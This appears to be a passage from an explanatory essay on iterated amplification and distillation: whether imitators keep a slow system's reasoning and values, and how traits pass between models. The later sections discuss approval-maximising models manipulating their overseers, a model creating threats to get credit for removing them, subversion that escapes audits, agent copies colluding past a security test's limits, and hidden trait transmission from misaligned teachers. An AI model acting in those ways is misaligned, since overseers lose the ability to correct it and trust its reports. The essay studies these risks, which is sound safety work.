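The next team needs members that can still work in a team. *ReSAIL* (2026) studied a related problem in self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information in its input. The student trains to act well without that information, then becomes the teacher for the next cycle. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, repeating this cycle with Qwen3-4B didn't reliably improve the model further. Ordinary training does nothing to preserve the model's skill at using the extra information, so *ReSAIL* adds a separate objective to preserve it.

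A team could fail in the same way. If a model trains only to answer immediately, it may get worse at splitting questions or using other models' reports, which would weaken the next team. In the 2018 system, this couldn't happen to the coordinator, $H'$, because it was a separate network. Lee and colleagues train the model on both the coordinator's and the workers' records, so it gets practice at both jobs.

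Repetition might also strengthen habits that nobody intended to teach. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this without a team or any other amplification. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They gave a model a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, trained a fresh copy of the original model on its outputs, and repeated this for up to 20 cycles. A language model scored each generation's trait out of 100, and they counted a rise of at least 15 points, in the fourth cycle or later, as strengthening.

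With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of 270 trials that trained on free-form documents showed amplification, and small changes to the setup could prevent it. For example, superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started from 24 examples but faded almost to nothing with 26. When a trait did grow, the text usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of lucky emojis.

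A different kind of training, which taught each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, reliably made traits grow when each cycle continued from the last model's weights. The growth mostly stopped when each cycle restarted from the original model. The 2018 cycles and those of Srivastava and colleagues and Lee and colleagues all continue from the last model's weights, but none uses this preference training. Srivastava and colleagues also penalise the student for moving away from the original model.

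Developers can repeat self-distillation, using an external reward to guide it. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a released model, describes training the model with reinforcement learning until progress slowed, then using its responses as better starting data for another model, which was trained further with reinforcement learning. For web searches, the reward was the accuracy of the final answer. This shows that alternating between distillation and reinforcement learning can be practical, but most of the progress may come from the reward.

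### Has anyone tested the full cycle?

The studies that repeat the cycle differ in what the copies do for one another and in what the student learns:

| Study | How the copies help | What the student learns to write | Answer key or outside score in training | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Answer subquestions | The final answer | No | Continuous |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Debate | A solution and an answer | No | Two |
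| Lee and colleagues | Divide up a project | The coordinator's and workers' steps | No | Two |
| Roe and colleagues | Not at all | Its predecessor's kind of text | No | Up to 20 |

Only the 2018 experiments combined all the parts of the original proposal, and they used small networks on toy tasks. Lee and colleagues come closest with a modern language model, but their students don't learn to answer immediately without the team.

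A direct test would be to train a language model on a team's final answers alone, return it to the team as a helper, and repeat this several times. To pass, the later models would have to answer questions that the first team could not. The permutation task included such questions, because a coordinator with untrained helpers could compute cubes but not sixth powers.

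## Does the imitator keep the deliberation?

In the 2018 permutation task, the trained network immediately answered a question that its teacher had split into two halves and a lookup. A right answer doesn't show how the network found it. To find $\sigma^{13}(1)$ on the loop 1 → 4 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 1, the network might work out the same two halves inside its layers. It might instead use the fact that 13 steps around a loop of five end in the same place as three, and take three steps. If every loop in its training data had five items, it might also have learned to take three steps whatever the loop's length. It would then give wrong answers on loops of six, where 13 steps end in the same place as one.

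An imitator that gives the same answers as its teacher may be computing the teacher's steps internally, using another valid method, or relying on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases. Accuracy on familiar questions can't distinguish these possibilities. Questions that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as longer loops, can expose a shortcut. But two valid methods give the same answers everywhere, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to look at the network's internal values and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

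The refund shop could check for the account-age shortcut by testing both systems on false claims from old accounts and true claims from new ones. If the imitator's accuracy collapses on these claims and the slow system's doesn't, the imitator probably learned the wrong rule.

### Meta's experiments on five tasks

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested answer-only distillation at Meta with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that is now well out of date. They ran a slow method on questions without using known answers and mostly kept the results on which repeated runs agreed. They discarded the intermediate text and trained the same model to give the results directly.

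The slow method depended on the task. For joining the last letters of words and for keeping track of coin flips, the model first rephrased the question in more detail. For trivia questions that came with a biased hint, it rewrote the question without the hint. To judge which of two replies was better, it used branch-solve-merge, which lists criteria, scores the replies on each one separately and averages the scores. For school maths it wrote a chain of thought. The scores were:

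| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Distilled copy | Tokens, slow method | Tokens, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 | 26 |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 | 50 |
| Trivia with a biased hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
| Judging replies | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 | 4 |
| School maths | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 | 18 |

When the task is judging replies, the score is how often the verdicts agree with people's. The copy scored higher than its teacher, branch-solve-merge, while writing only 4 tokens. It also scored higher on a different set of questions, with 72.4% agreement against the teacher's 64.5%. Some of this improvement probably comes from how Yu and colleagues filtered the training data. Branch-solve-merge changed its verdict about 30% of the time when the two replies swapped places, and a verdict that changes can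 match the human choice in at most one of the two orders. They trained the copy only on verdicts that stayed the same after the swap, and its own verdicts then changed only 12% of the time.

On the letter task, the copy more than doubled its teacher's score, so it can't simply have absorbed the teacher's method. As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, and accuracy rose from 30% to 69.5% without the slow method. Practice and filtering can therefore account for more than half of the copy's gain. The copy's answers were also about 26 tokens long, enough to name each letter before joining them, so it may not have been working in a single pass.

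With coin flips, the same control brought no improvement (54.5%), so the copy's gain seems to come from the slow method. But adding the words "Flip means reverse" and a request for a yes or no raised the direct score to 66.8%, an improvement about half as large as the copy's. Rephrasing apparently helped partly by clarifying the word "flip", which means the same thing in every question. A model needs to work out such a meaning only once and can then keep it in its weights.

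School maths offers no such shortcut, because each problem has its own intermediate results. The copy trained on 7,461 problems but did no better than the original model did when shown eight examples and asked to answer directly. Errors in the training answers can't explain this, because about 57% of those answers were right, and a copy that had learned to produce similar ones would have scored near 57%. AgentArk's students, trained on answers alone, showed a milder version of the same split, losing accuracy on maths but gaining it on a medical exam.

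Judging may have been easier to copy because its parts are independent. The score for clarity doesn't depend on the score for accuracy, so a network can assess both at once. In a maths problem, the second calculation often needs the result of the first.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

Each layer of a network can use only the results of earlier layers, so an 80-layer network can do at most 80 layers of dependent work in one pass. If the network first writes a 2,000-token analysis, the longest chain of dependent work grows to about 160,000 layers. Answer-only distillation trains the imitator to skip the analysis, which limits it to 80 layers again.

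Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can compute anything that a logic circuit with $T$ gates can if it writes $T$ intermediate tokens. Without those tokens, it can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. They assumed that the number of layers stays fixed while questions get longer without limit, and that the network stores each value with a fixed number of bits.

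What a single pass can compute depends on the assumption about bits. With a fixed number of bits, it can't tell whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd number of 1s, a problem called parity. If the number of bits can grow slowly with the length of the string, a single pass can solve parity. But if a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits is true, it still couldn't work out the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects.

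Neither result rules out copying a particular slow system. Both concern questions of unlimited length, whereas a refund analysis of 2,000 tokens may contain only four or five steps that depend on one another. The order in which a model writes its steps can also make a problem look more sequential than it is. Adding 25 numbers one after another takes 24 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes only five rounds.

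### Taking the steps away gradually

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether training would find such a rearrangement, using small transformers and simple machines that move from state to state. Most of the machines were counters. A counter of order 7 keeps a running total of its inputs and goes back to 0 whenever it reaches 7, as a clock does at 12. The transformer sees 15 to 25 inputs and has to give the final state.

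Training on the final states alone failed, but training on sequences that included every intermediate state worked easily. Tsilivis and colleagues then removed the intermediate states from the training sequences a few at a time, starting at the beginning. Deng, Choi and Shieber had introduced this method in 2024 and used it on the multiplication of large numbers. Many of the networks ended up answering directly, with more than 95% accuracy on new sequences from the same source. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because there were far more possible sequences than training examples.

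The networks don't seem to have kept the original steps, at least not one per layer. Some succeeded with a single layer. At a fixed number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones, and those with 25 layers did poorly even though they had a layer for every step. A network can track any such machine for $T$ steps with a number of layers proportional to $\log T$ by combining steps in parallel, much as in the addition by pairs.

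Counters of prime order were harder to learn this way than counters of nearby orders. A counter of order 12 can be split into counters of orders 3 and 4, because the two remainders together determine the total. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a network's width then needs to grow only with 3 + 4. A counter of order 11 can't be split this way. They suggest that splitting makes composite orders easier to learn. This can't fully explain the result, because order 16 was easier than 11 or 13 even though 16 is a power of a single prime and can't be split either.

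Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the networks on unfamiliar sequences, whose inputs had an unusual total. Networks that wrote out every state lost little accuracy, but many that answered directly did much worse. In the two training runs that the paper traces in detail, accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences fell progressively as the networks wrote out fewer steps, while accuracy on familiar ones held up.

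A counter of order 7 illustrates a possible reason. Twenty-five random inputs from 0 to 6 add up to about 75, and almost always to between 45 and 105. A network that adds all the inputs before finding the remainder is therefore trained mostly on totals in that range. If most of the inputs are 6s, the total is close to 150, and what the network learned may not work for totals that large. A network that writes every state only adds two numbers below 7 at a time, and all 49 combinations appear in training. Tsilivis and colleagues propose a similar explanation but haven't confirmed it.

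They also prove that gradual removal can work perfectly for one task, again parity but over a hidden selection of the input bits. Learning this from final answers alone is believed to be computationally hard. If the training sequences at first include the running result after each selected bit and then lose those results one by one, a simplified one-layer transformer provably learns to answer every possible input correctly in a single pass. But the proof gives the network a fixed component that already turns any total into odd or even. The network only has to learn which bits to add up, so the part that seems to fail in the experiments can't fail here.

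A network can learn to answer directly and still be able to write out its steps. Tsilivis and colleagues found that one network could learn to do both when trained on sequences with different numbers of steps, each with a hint about the length of the answer. A developer could then use direct answers for ordinary inputs and ask for the steps when an input looks strange.

### Why skipping steps makes learning harder

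Removing steps gradually works better than removing them all at once because the network has less to learn at each stage. In the parity task, a network that can already combine the first five hidden bits has to find only one more. A network that sees only final answers must find all the hidden bits at once, and finding some of them does not improve its predictions. With four hidden bits, for example, knowing any three does not help predict whether the number of 1s is odd.

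Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, analyse this for a simplified one-layer transformer. If an answer depends on $r$ inputs jointly and on no smaller group of them, and the network has to choose among $m$ positions, the useful part of the training signal shrinks in proportion to $m^{-r}$. The number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as

$$n \propto m^{2(r-1)}.$$

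With written steps, each new result depends on two earlier ones, so $r$ is 2. If the steps form a tree, hiding one level raises $r$ to 4, and hiding two raises it to 8. With 20 positions, raising $r$ from 2 to 4 multiplies the number of examples by 160,000.

Many questions don't have this structure. To say which continent the Louvre is in, a model might write that the Louvre is in Paris, Paris is in France, and France is in Europe. But ordinary text also links the Louvre directly to Europe, so a model can skip the intermediate steps. Li, Li and colleagues measured many such direct links in general-knowledge questions, and more dependencies that they couldn't reduce to simpler ones in school maths. This fits the pattern in Meta's results. It also means that good scores on general knowledge are poor evidence that an imitator has internalised any reasoning.

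They built a test without such associations, using short stories that encode chains of true-or-false conditions about invented characters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 100% when it wrote its steps and 77.9% when a few blank tokens replaced them. When training also pulled the network's internal values at those blanks towards its values for the written steps, the score rose to 95.0%, and the model still ran 54 times faster than with written steps. The test stories had the same range of lengths as the training stories, 3 to 10 steps, so the result doesn't show what happens on longer chains.

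### Colouring familiar and unfamiliar graphs

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) gives an especially clear example of failure on unfamiliar cases. One of its tasks was graph colouring, in which a model must colour each point in a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The 10,000 training graphs needed three or four colours, and the harder test graphs needed six. The teacher was Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, and the imitator was the same model with reasoning switched off.

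For some imitators they used supervised fine-tuning, leaving out all or part of the teacher's reasoning. For others they used on-policy distillation with a twist. Before scoring the imitator's attempt, the teacher also read the opening part of its own earlier reasoning, which the imitator never saw. Training therefore pushed the imitator to carry on as though it had already done that part. Some of the results were:

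| Model | Familiar graphs | Six colours, same type of graph | Six colours, another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92% | 45% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 88.7% | 11.4% | 26.2% |
| Fine-tuned with 70% of the reasoning left out | 94.2% | 52.7% | 72.1% |
| On-policy, with 70% of the reasoning hidden | 97.5% | 79.5% | 88.3% |
| On-policy, with all of the reasoning hidden | 11.5% | 10.5% | 10.6% |

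On familiar graphs, the imitator trained only on answers scored within four points of the teacher while writing 68 tokens instead of about 6,000. On graphs needing six colours, its accuracy fell by a factor of almost eight, while the teacher's only halved.

We don't know how the answer-only imitator chooses colours. Since an answer lists the colours one after another, each choice can depend on the earlier ones, and a simple rule such as picking the first colour that doesn't clash would often work on easy graphs. The imitator had never practised on graphs that needed a fifth or sixth colour, but neither had the imitators that still wrote some reasoning, and they did better than the teacher on the harder graphs. What the answer-only imitator learned from the easy graphs mostly didn't carry over to the harder ones.

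Kalwar and colleagues conclude that their imitators absorbed the hidden part of the reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. Some of the imitators' traces do read as if they began in the middle. In school maths, an imitator trained with all of the reasoning hidden reached about 92%, close to the teacher's 94%, with an eighth of the tokens. But that is still nearly 300 tokens, far more than it takes to state a number, and the model had already scored 86% at about that length before training. The imitator was probably writing brief working in its answer. Llama 2's distilled copy had little room to do this in 18 tokens. Training with nothing hidden also shortened the maths traces about as much as hiding 70% did, so shorter output is weak evidence that an imitator does the missing reasoning internally.

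### Losing the ability to think longer

An answer-only imitator can also lose something that tests of direct answers don't measure. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only DeepSeek-R1's final responses to general science and reasoning questions, and another on R1's reasoning as well. On 198 difficult science questions, the original model scored 29.0%. The answer-only version scored 34.0% using an average of 321 tokens, and the version trained on full traces scored 37.6% using an average of 8,741.

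The answer-only version got more than half of the improvement with less than a twenty-fifth of the tokens. But when instructed to think carefully, it wrote 541 tokens and scored 32.4%, no better than before. Training on answers had apparently not taught it to use extra tokens productively. The version trained on traces, in contrast, wrote more than 5,000 tokens even when instructed to answer directly.

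Li, Emad and colleagues got a more flexible model by training on full traces only for questions where R1 and a model without long reasoning disagreed, and on final responses for the rest. It scored 34.5% when told to answer directly, using about 800 tokens, and 38.9% when made to think, using about 7,600. The second score is 1.3 points above that of the model trained only on traces, although only 36% of its own training examples contained reasoning. On a test of 198 questions, that gap is only two or three answers, so the flexibility matters more than the higher score.

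### Running the layers several times

Looped networks are a compromise between one pass and thousands, since each extra loop allows more steps that depend on earlier ones, without adding parameters or written words. Some large problems need only a few loops. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that a looped transformer can determine whether two points in a graph are connected, using a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size.

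LOTUS places a block of blank tokens between the question and the answer and runs the model over the whole block several times. In training, the model's internal values at each blank position must predict a particular token of a written solution. The trained model writes none of the solution tokens and goes directly from the blanks to the answer.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LOTUS came within one point of written reasoning on school maths, and its thinking was 2.5 to 6.9 times faster, depending on how wordy the written version was. Earlier methods of reasoning in internal values had fallen behind written reasoning in models with more than a billion parameters. Fan and colleagues report that the loops and the training on individual steps were both essential. LOTUS shows that a model can stop writing its steps, but the training data must still include them, so it isn't answer-only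 distillation.

It also gives a rare view of what the model computes. When Fan and colleagues converted the final internal values back into words, they recovered most of the written steps, as expected, since training rewarded this. They also sometimes found valid steps that weren't in the training solutions, which is more informative. Still, the readable steps may not be the ones that produce the answer. To show that they are, someone would have to change a step inside the network and see the answer change to match.

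### Look-ahead inside a chess network

The chess program Leela's network learned from a search's visit counts without seeing any lines of play. Even so, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs that the network uses information about later moves when it picks a move without search.

Their main experiment compared two nearly identical positions. They took a puzzle that the network solves and made a small change, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the winning line no longer worked but a weaker network's output barely changed. They then ran the network on the original position and swapped in its internal values from the altered one, one square at a time. Swapping the values for most squares made little difference, but swapping those for squares where later moves of the winning line would land had unusually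 large effects on the probability of the right first move.

They also found connections in the network that carry information from the square of a later move back to the square of the first move. Cutting one such connection made the network much less likely to choose the right move. A simple classifier using only the network's internal values predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

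These results apply to positions in which the network finds a single best line. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and they call their finding an existence proof. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the finding to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network evaluates several lines at once, though how it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

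This is some of the best evidence that an imitator trained only on answers can develop deliberation of its own. The experiments show that Leela's network represents moves from promising lines, but not that it finds them by copying the search's method of averaging over many positions. It may use a different method, such as recognising patterns of attack that tend to lead to those moves.

Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee that the network will play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, stopping at a middle layer would have given the right move, but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate, often in just two moves.

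Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on 8,648 such positions and found that look-ahead worked much as usual, with somewhat smaller effects. The right move was a sacrifice in 87% of these positions, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its last layers seem to favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. Shifting the network's internal values away from safe play let it solve 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. The same shift might well worsen its play in quieter positions, but the result is causal evidence that a habit of playing safe can override a correct calculation.

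A wrong answer on an unfamiliar case therefore doesn't prove that the imitator lacks the right method. The network's other output, which estimates the chances of winning, favored the position after the right move in 97% of these puzzles. Comparing two outputs takes much less work than examining the network's layers, and it could help a developer find cases where an imitator computes something that its answer doesn't reflect.

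### Does copied reasoning do any work?

An imitator trained on traces writes out its deliberation in readable text, but it may not use what it writes. The written steps could supply results that later steps need, or they could help only by giving the network more forward passes, regardless of the words. Training on the traces might also improve the model's knowledge and habits in ways that would show even if it skipped the steps.

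Researchers can test this by damaging the traces in the training data. *Beyond Semantics*, a 2025 paper by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and others, trained small transformers to write out the steps of a search and then solve a maze or similar planning problem. Replacing the traces with ones from unrelated problems left accuracy about the same, and sometimes improved it on unfamiliar problems. *Masked Self-Distillation*, which Kambhampati also worked on, cites this and similar findings for the claim that there is "no causal connection between trace correctness and final-answer correctness".

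Experiments with a large language model point to a more limited conclusion. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Dacheng Li and colleagues damaged long reasoning traces in several ways before training the model on them. Traces that led to wrong answers were almost as useful as correct ones, but shuffling or deleting steps did far more harm. This model therefore needed examples in which each step followed from the last, even if the details were wrong. It had already been trained on a good deal of maths, so it could presumably supply correct details itself. The maze networks had no earlier training, which makes their success with irrelevant traces more puzzling.

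Even if the traces don't have to be correct, the imitator may still need to write the tokens. Kalwar and colleagues ask whether a model has to write out its reasoning at all, and their results suggest that it does for graph colouring. On-policy training with all of the reasoning hidden produced an imitator that scored 12% on familiar graphs, compared with 97% for imitators that still wrote a few thousand tokens. But removing a trace removes both its contents and the extra passes through the model, so the drop doesn't show which of them mattered. Training an imitator on the same number of meaningless tokens in place of the reasoning would help separate the two.

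Damaging the training data also shows only what the imitator needs in order to learn. To find out whether it uses its reasoning on a particular case, a developer has to change the reasoning while the imitator is working. The refund shop could change "signed for by a neighbour" to "signed for by the customer" in an analysis and let the imitator finish from there. An imitator that relies on its analysis should then be more likely to refuse the claim. If such edits hardly ever change its decisions, it is probably deciding from the request alone, as an answer-only imitator would, and the shop is paying for 2,000 tokens that don't affect the decision.

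## Do the slow system's values and visible reasons survive copying?

Suppose the refund shop's slow system treats customers fairly. It asks for a photograph when the evidence is weak, and it never refuses a claim just to save money. An imitator could match nearly all its logged decisions without learning to be fair, because on most requests the fair action is also the obvious one. If copies of such an imitator then join the next team, the next imitator will learn from a team less fair than the original.

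### An argument by induction

Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to make AI systems more capable while keeping them aligned with what people want. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra illustrates the dilemma behind the proposal with a personal assistant. A developer could reward the assistant for its user's eventual satisfaction. It might then discover better methods than any human's, but it might also raise the measured satisfaction in ways the user would hate. Training it to imitate a human assistant is safer but limits it to roughly human ability. Christiano hopes to exceed that limit through many rounds of safe copying.

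The safety argument works like a mathematical induction. Let $H$ be the human overseer and $A_n$ the model after $n$ rounds. The argument needs three premises:

- **Base case:** $H$ is trustworthy, and the first model, $A_0$, is aligned.
- **Amplification:** if $A_n$ is aligned, so is the team made up of $H$ and many copies of $A_n$.
- **Distillation:** if that team is aligned, so is $A_{n+1}$, the model trained to reproduce its results.

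If all three hold, every later model is aligned, however capable it becomes. Cotra presents the premises as things that seem necessary, though probably not sufficient. (Whether the models become capable at all depends on the separate dispute about dividing problems.)

The base case fails if the overseer is careless or malicious, or if the first model already misunderstands what the overseer wants. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable summary of his views, the process would start with a question-answering system so limited that its overseer could recognise anything dangerous it did.

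The amplification premise can fail even when every member of the team means well. In the FAQ's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing views as a subgoal, and another group, which hasn't been told what the views are for, reaches the target by counting every view three times. A strangely persuasive argument could also mislead a whole group whose members behave well on ordinary questions. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that many supposedly isolated copies of an AI agent had cooperated during a security test and gone beyond the test's limits.

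The distillation premise fails if training loses some of the team's good aims or adds bad ones. Even a small chance of failure compounds when the cycle repeats. If each amplification and each distillation independently has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives 100 rounds is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. At 99.9%, it is about 82%.

### What an imperfect copy might lose

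Yudkowsky accepts that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. He sees this as the most promising part of Christiano's idea, because ordinary training has trouble ruling out unwanted extra behavior. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but would find it much harder to check that the program doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would write only what that programmer would have written.

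But imitating a system exactly may be harder than outperforming it. A Go program that beats a historical master is easier to build than one that imitates him so well that a scholar can't tell the difference. Similarly, a person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. Yudkowsky therefore expects that any system able to copy a person exactly would already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Developers would have to make that system safe before using it to make anything else safe.

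The safety of an inexact copy depends on the kind of error. A copy that is the same person but slightly less clever would probably still be good. A copy that only passes for the person in conversation could have any flaw that the people talking to it would miss. In later rounds, the training also has to copy teams of these imperfect copies.

Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible. He thinks a copy can make many mistakes and still be safe if it isn't pursuing something its overseer would object to. For example, a refund model that sometimes misreads dates is a nuisance, but one that picks whichever reading lets it refuse the claim is much worse, even if it makes fewer errors overall.

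To rule out such models, Christiano wants a more capable overseer with some access to the model's internal workings, so that the overseer can tell when an action serves a bad purpose. He also wants methods for finding the rare situations where a model would behave terribly. He calls both problems hard and says he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either proved impossible to solve.

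The team could act as this overseer because it should be stronger than the model it is training. The FAQ describes each round as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation. But an aligned team could still fail to detect bad aims, so the induction also depends on the team being able to recognise any harmful aim that distillation might introduce.

Good average performance can't establish that a fast imitator has kept the slow system's values. If the imitator behaves badly in one situation in 100,000, a random test of 10,000 situations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance is higher if the bad behaviour appears only in situations unlike those in the test.

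The FAQ accepts that details would get lost over many rounds of copying, and that instructions passed down through 100 layers of assistants would become badly distorted. To address this, it proposes aiming for corrigibility. A corrigible assistant is cautious about whether it is really helping, asks when it is unsure and lets people correct it. Christiano's intuition is that corrigibility is fairly simple to learn and that a somewhat corrigible assistant would want to become more so.

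A toy model shows what this could achieve. Suppose each round of copying adds one unit of distortion and multiplies the existing distortion by $r$:

$$d_{n+1} = r\,d_n + 1.$$

Starting from no distortion, 100 rounds produce 100 units of distortion if $r = 1$. If each round corrects a fifth of the existing distortion, so that $r = 0.8$, the total never exceeds five. If distortions reinforce themselves and $r = 1.05$, the total is about 2,600. Christiano's intuition amounts to the claim that $r$ is below 1. Yudkowsky doubts this because he thinks accepting correction conflicts with most kinds of capable thinking and would be hard to learn from labelled examples. The FAQ says corrigibility may turn out not to be safely learnable, and that Christiano would be far more pessimistic in that case.

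### Matching the team or winning its approval

A developer could train the imitator to give the answers the team would give, or to give answers the team would rate highly. The difference grows as the imitator gets better at its task. A perfect imitator gives exactly the team's answers, while a model that maximises ratings gives whatever answers score highest, including ones the team would never have thought of. If the refund team rates explanations by how well documented they seem, such a model may learn to cite the delivery record in ways that sound convincing but mislead.

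A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considers imitating the team safe but optimising a reward from the team unsafe. Yudkowsky similarly expects that a clever system trained to win the approval of people with limited time and ability will find ways to manipulate them.

Rewarding individual actions might reduce this risk, but another commenter pointed out that a model could create a threat in order to get credit for removing it. One reply was to reward changes in how good the situation looks to a person. If $V(s)$ is the person's rating of situation $s$, creating the threat then costs as much as removing it earns. But over $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

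$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\bigr] = V(s_T) - V(s_0).$$

The model is therefore still maximising how good the final situation looks. The defender answered that this would be acceptable over short periods, when people can follow what the model is doing.

The critics' concern applies to the main part of Christiano's plan, which is training models for their overseers' approval. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, imitation gets each new model started, but most of the safety is supposed to come from this approval training, contrary to the common impression that the plan relies on imitation alone. The overseers would rate each action, as if on a scale from 1 to 5. They would also question the model about its reasons, occasionally investigate its answers in depth and punish any subversion severely.

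The FAQ compares these checks to tax audits. Suppose subversion gains a model $G$ if it succeeds and costs it $P$ if it is caught, and the overseers catch it with probability $q$. Subversion doesn't pay if

$$qP > (1-q)G.$$

If the overseers investigate 1% of actions and always recognise subversion when they investigate, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. If they recognise only half of it, the penalty must be more than 199 times the gain. If a trick is too subtle for them to recognise, $q$ is zero and no penalty is large enough. The argument also assumes that training produces a model that weighs penalties as a taxpayer does.

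A model can be trained on scores of its own attempts without being rewarded for finding the most highly rated text. In on-policy distillation, the imitator gets the best average score by matching the teacher's probabilities, so it gains nothing by finding text that the teacher rates as more probable than the teacher's usual output.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even pure imitation can copy more than the developer intended. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything except numbers and separators. They train a student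 on the rest, without the cat instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to choose cats.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and one small training step changes the teacher's parameters by $\Delta_T$. The teacher's outputs for an input $x$ then change by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J(x)$ measures how sensitive each output is to each parameter. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by

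$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[J(x)^\top J(x)\bigr]\Delta_T,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training inputs. It follows that

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs depend on its parameters in a different way and the argument no longer works. The argument also covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the explanation to longer training with experiments on handwritten digits. It warns that a student could inherit a misaligned teacher's behaviour from a dataset that contains no bad outputs.

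Experiments from 2026 complicate the role of the shared start. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small Pythia models on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They counted a student as clearly affected if it gave that animal a higher probability than any of the control students, which had learned from unbiased teachers' numbers:

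| What teacher and student had in common | Students clearly affected | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the original training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can therefore pass between models that don't share starting weights, but they pass much more strongly between copies of one model. In another family of models, OLMo, the median rise was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for the other pairs. OLMo pairs that shared only their starting weights showed no larger rise than pairs that shared neither the weights nor the training text. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models came after long training that also made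 the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

The signal in the numbers can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The resulting lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A filter that checks each list for hidden messages would find nothing, because the signal is in the frequencies across the whole dataset.

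Traits also passed through on-policy distillation, with no consistent advantage when the teacher and student were the same model. The students continued passages of ordinary text, and the experimenters filtered out animal references. But the teacher's probabilities could still favour the word "bear" where it didn't appear in the text, so developers who check only the training text would miss this channel. Dropping animal names from the loss greatly reduced the effect but did not quite eliminate it.

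Testing the teacher's behaviour isn't enough either. Some teachers got their preference from training on documents that mentioned it. Moving the mentions from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about equally biased, but their students picked up much less of the preference.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is in practice. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a low-compute training method that freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them, whose complexity is limited by a number called the rank. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. At rank 32, the figure fell to 20% or less when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation)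 differed between training and testing. The effect disappeared when training changed all the weights.

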